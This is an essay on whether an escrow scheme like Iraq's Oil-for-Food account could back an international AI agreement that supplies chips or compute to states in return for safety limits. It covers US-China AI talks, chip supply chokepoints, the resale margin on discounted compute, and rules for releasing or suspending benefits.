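*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) ties the sharing of AI's benefits to safety limits. It is modeled on "Atoms for Peace", President Dwight Eisenhower's December 1953 proposal to the UN to use the US lead in nuclear technology to promote peaceful uses while reducing the danger of weapons. The United States and its democratic allies would regulate their own AI for safety, share its benefits with other countries, and use tools such as chip export controls to keep outsiders from undercutting the arrangement. The same group of states would therefore control the chips and decide which countries qualified for a share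 of the benefits.

A fund could withdraw some benefits more easily than others. It could not recover money already spent or stop a downloaded model from working, but it could end computing time or access to a model on its own servers the next day. A country would naturally prefer to be given 1,000 chips, but the fund would lose control of them on delivery. If the fund instead paid for the use of 1,000 chips three months at a time, it could reconsider four times a year.

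If a fund paid by the quarter, a health ministry or a university would also have to rely on a service it could lose because of something the defence ministry did. This objection applies to all four designs, but it is stronger here because the aim is to bring AI into hospitals and schools. A fund could protect basic services and put conditions only on advanced compute, but the state would then have less to lose.

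The MAGIC proposal calls for broad international participation but acknowledges that fear of misuse may lead to more selective recruitment. That might exclude states without frontier AI of their own, which have the most reason to join, or give them less access than other members.

The leading states would have to supply most of what the fund distributes, and the current American government seems unlikely to do so. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Trump has made clear he does not want to share the American lead with China. China has its own models and chips, so it would need little help from a fund. A fund might persuade smaller states to sign, but the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for an AI agreement, would be donors and would need other reasons to accept limits.

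### What Washington and Beijing are discussing

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). On 25 September, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for the two governments to warn each other about incidents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Beijing confirmed the dialogue and the channel but called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two sides promised another exchange by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

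On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control (Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026)). Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Reports of the summit do not mention a separate session of the dialogue.

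Experts who spoke to VOA expected the talks to produce a system for reporting incidents, not technological cooperation or broad rules for AI. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first need a law or system requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, thought the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship would allow, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

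Neither the United States nor China has publicly offered to trade chips for limits on AI. Trump has treated chips as part of the trade relationship, and allowed the H200 sales after an earlier summit with Xi. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that he put off tougher chip limits before the Shenzhen meeting, telling reporters that "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there". He also suggested that the United States might sell China its Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, in two or three years if they were no longer the most advanced.

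## Would the account's design work for an AI agreement?

Nobody can yet test a deal that trades chips for limits on AI, but the oil cases show what can happen when outsiders hold something a state wants and attach conditions to its release.

Most published analogies for AI agreements are nuclear treaties. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* starts from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which 191 states have joined. A state that breaks that treaty can lose access to peaceful nuclear technology and face sanctions from the Security Council. In the AI version, a violator could lose its compute licences or its right to trade.

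The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would start enforcement with diplomacy and sanctions. *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites a finding by Hoffman and others that treaties have worked better when they dealt with trade or finance and had enforcement mechanisms. An escrow account fits that description, but the finding may not carry over. In a trade treaty, countries usually exchange similar concessions, such as one tariff cut for another. Under an AI agreement of this kind, the two sides would exchange chips for restraint, and they would have to agree how much restraint a chip is worth.

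The table compares Iraq's account with a scheme that supplies compute or other AI benefits on conditions.

| Question | Iraq's oil money | Compute and other AI benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Do outsiders control a point it must pass? | Two approved outlets, but also open land borders | Yes for new chips, much less for chips already sold |
| Can the state get it elsewhere? | Yes, by smuggling oil | China makes its own chips; smaller states could try a rival supplier |
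| Whose is it? | Iraq earned it | It belongs to the donors |
| Can the holder tell permitted uses from forbidden ones? | Easily for wheat, with difficulty for pumps | More easily for finished services than for raw compute |
| What releases it? | Documents proving that goods had arrived | No agreed trigger, though inspectors could count some steps |
| Who holds it? | Banks acting for the UN | Data-centre companies, under some government's law |
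| Who suffers when it stops? | Civilians who need food and medicine | Everyone who has come to rely on the service |

### Chokepoints and substitutes

Iraq could sell cheap oil across its land borders to any willing neighbour. New AI chips are easier to track. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce AI agreements, notes that the supply chain depends on few companies even beyond TSMC. Only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A state that these companies refuse to supply has no other producer to buy from.

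Chips already sold are harder to control. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI, which found about 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, but on the order of a million chips might remain unaccounted for. Monitors can usually find very large data centres, but smaller ones are harder to find, especially if the owner is hiding them.

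Koopmanschap and Barten expect this part of enforcement to fail first, because better methods keep reducing the compute that a dangerous system requires. A hidden stock of chips can therefore do more each year, whereas a barrel of oil smuggled from Iraq was worth whatever oil cost that year.

A chokepoint also gives little influence over a state that can do without what passes through it. China turned down most of the H200s it could have bought. Smaller states have no chip industry, but they could turn to either the United States or China. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) point out in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that China has promised to support AI infrastructure in poorer countries and that the United States pledged $100 million in 2024 to widen access to AI in developing ones. If Washington suspended a state's chip supply, Beijing might replace some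 of it, and Washington might do the same if Beijing suspended supply. Iraq benefited from a similar rivalry when Russia and France were reluctant to act against Syria.

States can also buy AI services on the market. Dennis and colleagues found in January 2025 that people in most countries could already use the leading AI chatbots. A fund would therefore have to offer noticeably more than a state can buy with its own money, or no state would accept limits to get it.

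### Earnings and gifts

The money in the escrow account was Iraq's own earnings, and a binding Security Council decision required lawful buyers to pay into the account. An AI benefit-sharing scheme would distribute something that belongs to other states or to companies, and no resolution obliges them to provide it.

Iraq's oil paid for the wheat, the inspectors and the UN's own staff, so the governments on the 661 Committee could keep the programme running for years without asking their taxpayers for money. But countries that donate compute under an AI agreement would have to pay for it every year, including years when their voters wanted the money spent on something else.

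The recipient's claim is also weaker than Iran's, because Iran can say it has delivered the oil for which it wants payment, while a state waiting for chips has only a promise. Dennis and colleagues warn that leading AI states could renege, leaving a country that had planned around the benefits more vulnerable than before. They also fear that powerful states could use the benefits to force unrelated policies on weaker ones, as countries that control oil or financial infrastructure already do.

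An escrow account could reduce this danger if it held the donors' money. Suppose the donors pay a year's rent for a data centre into a bank in advance, and the bank pays the operator monthly. A new government in a donor country could refuse to contribute the next year, but it could not take back the remaining rent unless the recipient had broken a condition written in the agreement. BNP's collateral protected Iraq's suppliers similarly, because the cash was in place before they shipped anything.

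### Seeing what the compute is for

The 661 Committee could easily accept that wheat was food, but pumps and trucks were harder to judge because an army could also use them. Computing time is more like the pumps than the wheat, because the same thousand chips can analyze X-rays in the morning and help design a weapon in the afternoon.

How much the holder has to check depends on what it hands over. Dennis and colleagues distinguish two kinds of cloud service. Infrastructure services give customers direct access to the hardware over the internet, so they can build new kinds of AI. Platform services give customers the provider's ready-made tools to work with, which leaves fewer uses to worry about.

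Access to a finished model is narrower still. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers a joint project in which users in all the participating countries would access the trained model through one central service. It adds that states may want the weights themselves. Having the weights would put them in the position of a government with cash.

Anyone supplying raw compute would need to know what the chips were doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that international proposals depend on tools that do not yet exist at "governance grade". These include meters on the chip, cryptographic proof that a developer followed the rules when training a model, and ways to verify compliance without exposing private data.

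Even perfect meters on donated chips would not show whether a state had used them to free up its own. Suppose a state runs its hospital software on 5,000 chips of its own and then receives 10,000 chips reserved for hospitals. It can move the software to the new chips and give the old ones to its army, and every record of the donated chips would still be accurate. The imported food ration similarly relieved Iraq's government of some of the burden of feeding its people. Detecting the swap would require checking the state's whole stock of chips, which is much more intrusive than checking only the donated ones.

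### Who could hold it

When too much of the oil money was held at BNP, the UN could move some of it to other banks. Chips would be harder to move, because they sit in a building and are subject to the law of the country where it stands.

A neutral country might host the data center, but American export rules would still apply to most of the chips needed to repair and expand it. A government choosing between an American and a Chinese operator would also be choosing which of the two countries could cut off its access.

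Volcker and colleagues traced much of the trouble with Oil-for-Food to the Security Council's decision to leave operational control with a committee of diplomats, so that neither the Council nor the UN Secretariat was clearly in command. They recommended that the Council define the purpose and criteria of such a programme and delegate the work to officials. In an AI scheme, governments could write the conditions, a separate staff could run the service, and inspectors who answered to neither group could report on compliance. Iran's interim deal came close to this, because the IAEA certified the uranium but held none of the money.

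### Ten thousand cheap chips

Conditions on who gets compute can fail even when every chip is where it should be. Suppose a fund supplies a state with 10,000 chips for a year at $2 an hour each when the market price is $3, and the government chooses the users:

*margin = chips × hours × (market price − official price)*

*10,000 × 8,760 × ($3 − $2) = $87.6 million*

The example is invented, but the market price is realistic. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rented for $3.28 an hour on 7 September 2026.

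The $87.6 million is the gift, which is fine if hospitals and universities get the chips. But the government could assign the hours to friendly companies, which could resell them at $3. If it secretly asked for 30 cents an hour in return, it would collect $26.3 million and the companies would keep $61.3 million. Iraq's surcharges depended on the same kind of margin. The discount here is a third of the market price, far more than the 10 per cent Iraq usually demanded from its suppliers.

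It is also a lot of computing. Dennis and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, used $78 million worth of compute.

The government could use the margin to buy influence as well as to raise cash. The Independent Inquiry Committee found that Iraq at first allocated oil to American companies in the hope of softening Washington's attitude, and turned to Russian companies when that failed. A state allocating cheap compute could likewise favour companies from countries on the fund's board.

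**Market pricing.** The fund could charge the full $3 and give the state $87.6 million in money for named purposes. Reselling the hours would then earn nothing. The market price is hard to know, though. When CME Group (2026), which runs futures exchanges, announced contracts based on chip rents, its partner Silicon Data said that two companies could pay "wildly different prices" for the same capacity. Silicon Data's indexes should help, although The Information's *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* reported that the contracts would not get regulatory approval in time for their planned launch in October. If the fund relied on an index that was 5 per cent too low, it would leave a resale margin of 15 cents an hour, or $13.1 million a year.

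A fixed price also goes out of date. Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* cites data showing that the rent for an H100 rose 63 per cent in a month. A price correctly set at $3 would then be $1.89 too low, nearly twice the original gap. The fund would have to adjust the price monthly or even daily. Setting the oil price after each tanker had loaded helped to end Iraq's surcharges.

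**Named users.** An independent panel could assign the hours to particular hospitals and universities and forbid transfers. The hours would still be discounted, but fewer people could resell them. Naming the user in a contract would not be enough, since Glencore bought oil under ACTEC's name. Oil traders also began adding a clause to their contracts stating that nobody had paid a surcharge. The inquiry saw no sign that this reduced the payments, and one trader's agent admitted to fabricating such a statement afterwards. The data-centre operator would have to check who was logging in and whose work was running. If users still resold a fifth of the hours, the margin would be $17.5 million.

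The state's approved users could bid for the hours at auction. If the price settled at $2.90, the margin would be $8.8 million. The operator would still receive its $2, and the other 90 cents an hour, or $78.8 million over the year, could go into an escrow account for public purchases. But a bank would outbid a rural clinic, and a government that decided who could bid might keep the price down for bidders it favored.

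| Arrangement | User pays per hour | Margin left for resale ($ million a year) |
|---|---:|---:|
| The government chooses the users | $2.00 | 87.6 |
| A panel names the users, who resell a fifth of the hours | $2.00 | 17.5 |
| The price follows an index that is 5 per cent low | $2.85 | 13.1 |
| Users bid in an auction | $2.90 | 8.8 |

Market pricing with a separate grant looks best for most purposes, because the subsidy becomes a single sum that auditors can follow. But someone then has to check what the state buys with the $87.6 million and whether it pays a fair price, and the UN's checks on Iraq's purchases failed to prevent kickbacks.

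### When access stops

Money that a bank withholds is still there later, so Iran could hope to recover its frozen balances after ten years. But as 杨 explains in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*, compute cannot be stored like oil or gold, and the value of an idle hour is lost.

If inspectors suspended the 10,000 chips for 30 days over a suspected breach, the state would lose 7.2 million chip-hours and could not get them back even if it proved it had done nothing wrong. The operator could rent the chips to someone else at $3 an hour and earn $7.2 million more than the state would have paid. That would give the operator a reason to welcome suspensions, much as Iraq's central bank had a reason after 2003 not to confirm deliveries.

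The agreement could require the operator to pay that extra $7.2 million into an escrow account. If inspectors cleared the state, it would receive the money and could add the $14.4 million it had not spent on rent. Together these would buy back the lost hours at $3 an hour, but fewer if rents had risen. In the month to 7 September 2026, the rent for an H100 rose from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour, so money that bought 100 hours at the start would have bought 82 at the end.

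Losing computing time can do more harm than losing money, because a hospital cannot use next month's computing for this month's scans. At first a suspension might only delay some research, but the harm would grow as schools and clinics came to depend on the service. The threat of suspension would therefore grow stronger as it became harder to justify carrying out. A fund could follow the embargo's exemption for food and medicine by keeping, say, 2,000 of the chips running for health and education and suspending only the other 8,000.

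### Three rules for releasing benefits

The oil cases suggest three rules, each of which suits a different kind of agreement.

Iraq's account followed a purchase rule, under which the holder pays once it has proof that an approved user has received an approved item. For AI, the proof could be the operator's record that a named university had used its computing hours. This rule would suit a fund for poorer countries like the one the UN's advisory body recommended, which aims to get the benefits to people. It would do little to make AI safer. Iraq kept receiving food whether or not it admitted weapons inspectors, and a state under this rule could receive compute for its universities while its army used other chips however it liked.

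Under an instalment rule, the holder releases a portion after each verified step, as the six powers did with Iran's $4.2 billion. A state might receive 2,000 chips on signing, 4,000 more once it had registered its large data centres, and another 4,000 once inspectors had visited them. Inspectors can confirm these steps, much as they could weigh uranium. The rule would suit the opening stage of an agreement between parties that distrust each other. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft describes such a stage, with transparency and confidence-building measures before the full restrictions. But instalments work badly for permanent restraint, because a state registers a data centre once but has to refrain from forbidden training runs every day.

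Under a suspension rule, the state keeps its access until it breaks the agreement. This is the natural rule for a lasting limit, such as a ban on training AI systems above a certain size, but it also depends most heavily on monitoring. Suppose inspectors review 100 states four times a year, and five of the 400 reviews coincide with a real breach. If the monitoring catches four of the five and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest, it will produce about twelve alarms a year, eight of them false. If suspension were automatic, most of the suspensions would therefore fall on states that had complied.

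*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests increasingly strong responses to ambiguous evidence. The inspecting body could ask for clarification, investigate, demand closer monitoring, call for a temporary pause of some computing clusters, or impose partial penalties. It would also have to work out whether a cloud company or its customer was to blame for a violation, and whether the government was behind it. If a foreign customer had lied to a local data centre, the state would reasonably object to its hospitals losing compute as a result.

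| Rule | Model | What releases or stops the benefit | AI agreement it could serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Iraq, 1996–2003 | Proof of delivery to an approved user | A development fund for states without advanced AI |
| Instalment | Iran, 2014–15 | Each verified step | The opening stage of a safety agreement |
| Suspension | Iran's money in Qatar, 2023 | A breach stops it | A lasting limit on dangerous AI work |

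The Qatar case is a poor model for suspension in one respect, because the prisoner agreement did not cover the event that stopped the money. A state that accepted limits on AI would want written grounds for suspension and a body other than the donors to decide whether they applied.

### The veto

The Security Council could impose an embargo on Iraq because none of its five permanent members used its veto. Two of the five, the United States and China, are also the main states developing the most advanced AI, and Dennis and colleagues add that companies in France, another permanent member, are pursuing it. The Council therefore cannot impose an account like Iraq's on the states whose AI work matters most, and the United States or China could also use its veto to protect an ally. A treaty modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty would face the same obstacle whenever a violation was referred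 to the Council.

The United States and China have the least need for shared compute. They could agree to limit themselves, but each would be checking the other, and nobody would be holding a benefit for either. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an agreement of this kind, in which states use secure chips to show that they are following agreed rules. If one stopped, the others would retaliate by other means, probably including giving up the rules themselves. Arms control between rivals usually works this way, through the threat of losing the agreement.

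The United States and China could each deposit money with a neutral bank and lose it if they broke the agreement. To deter cheating, the deposit would have to exceed what a government expected to gain by breaking the limits. A government that believed advanced AI would decide its security would probably give up almost any deposit, and a dispute over whether it had cheated could itself end the agreement.

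Dennis and colleagues describe one situation in which a leading rival might receive conditional benefits. If the United States gained a very large lead, it could offer some of these benefits to competing states to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that this would be politically difficult.

### The case for the model and the case against it

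The account's design makes most sense for countries that host large data centres, or want to, but do not make advanced chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* identifies these countries as a problem for any agreement, since they could misuse the compute themselves or rent it to a party that had promised to limit its own. If the United States and China agreed on limits, both would want to prevent this. They could offer Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates a reliable supply of chips in return for inspections and checks on customers.

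Several things favour such a deal. The suppliers control new chips, and Gulf states have already accepted security conditions to get them. If Washington and Beijing agreed, host countries would also have no rival patron to turn to. An escrow account would protect the host country as well, because the donors could not withdraw prepaid benefits over an unrelated quarrel. Iraq's experience shows that such a deal does not require trust. Saddam Hussein's government and the Security Council were enemies, yet the account raised the food ration and kept most of the oil money out of the government's hands.

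The main argument against using this design for AI is that compute would be both the reward and the thing the agreement is meant to control. Food supplied to Iraq could not be made into weapons, but a state can use donated chips to train the system it promised not to build. Dennis and colleagues also cite models of competition in which sharing technology narrows the gap with the leaders and tempts a state to join a race it would otherwise have avoided.

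Controlling most of the flow may also not be enough, as Iraq's illicit purchasing showed. With AI, one hidden data centre might be enough to undermine the agreement, and the number of chips required would fall each year.

A fund could avoid handing over compute, the dangerous ingredient, by giving money, medicines developed with AI, or access to a finished model on its own servers. These gifts are safer, but they lose much of compute's appeal as an incentive because a state could replace them more easily than 10,000 advanced chips. Any rich country can give money, and other companies can offer models. Donors could reasonably choose to give chips to a host country under regular inspection, but the oil cases give them no good reason to do so for a state that refused inspectors.
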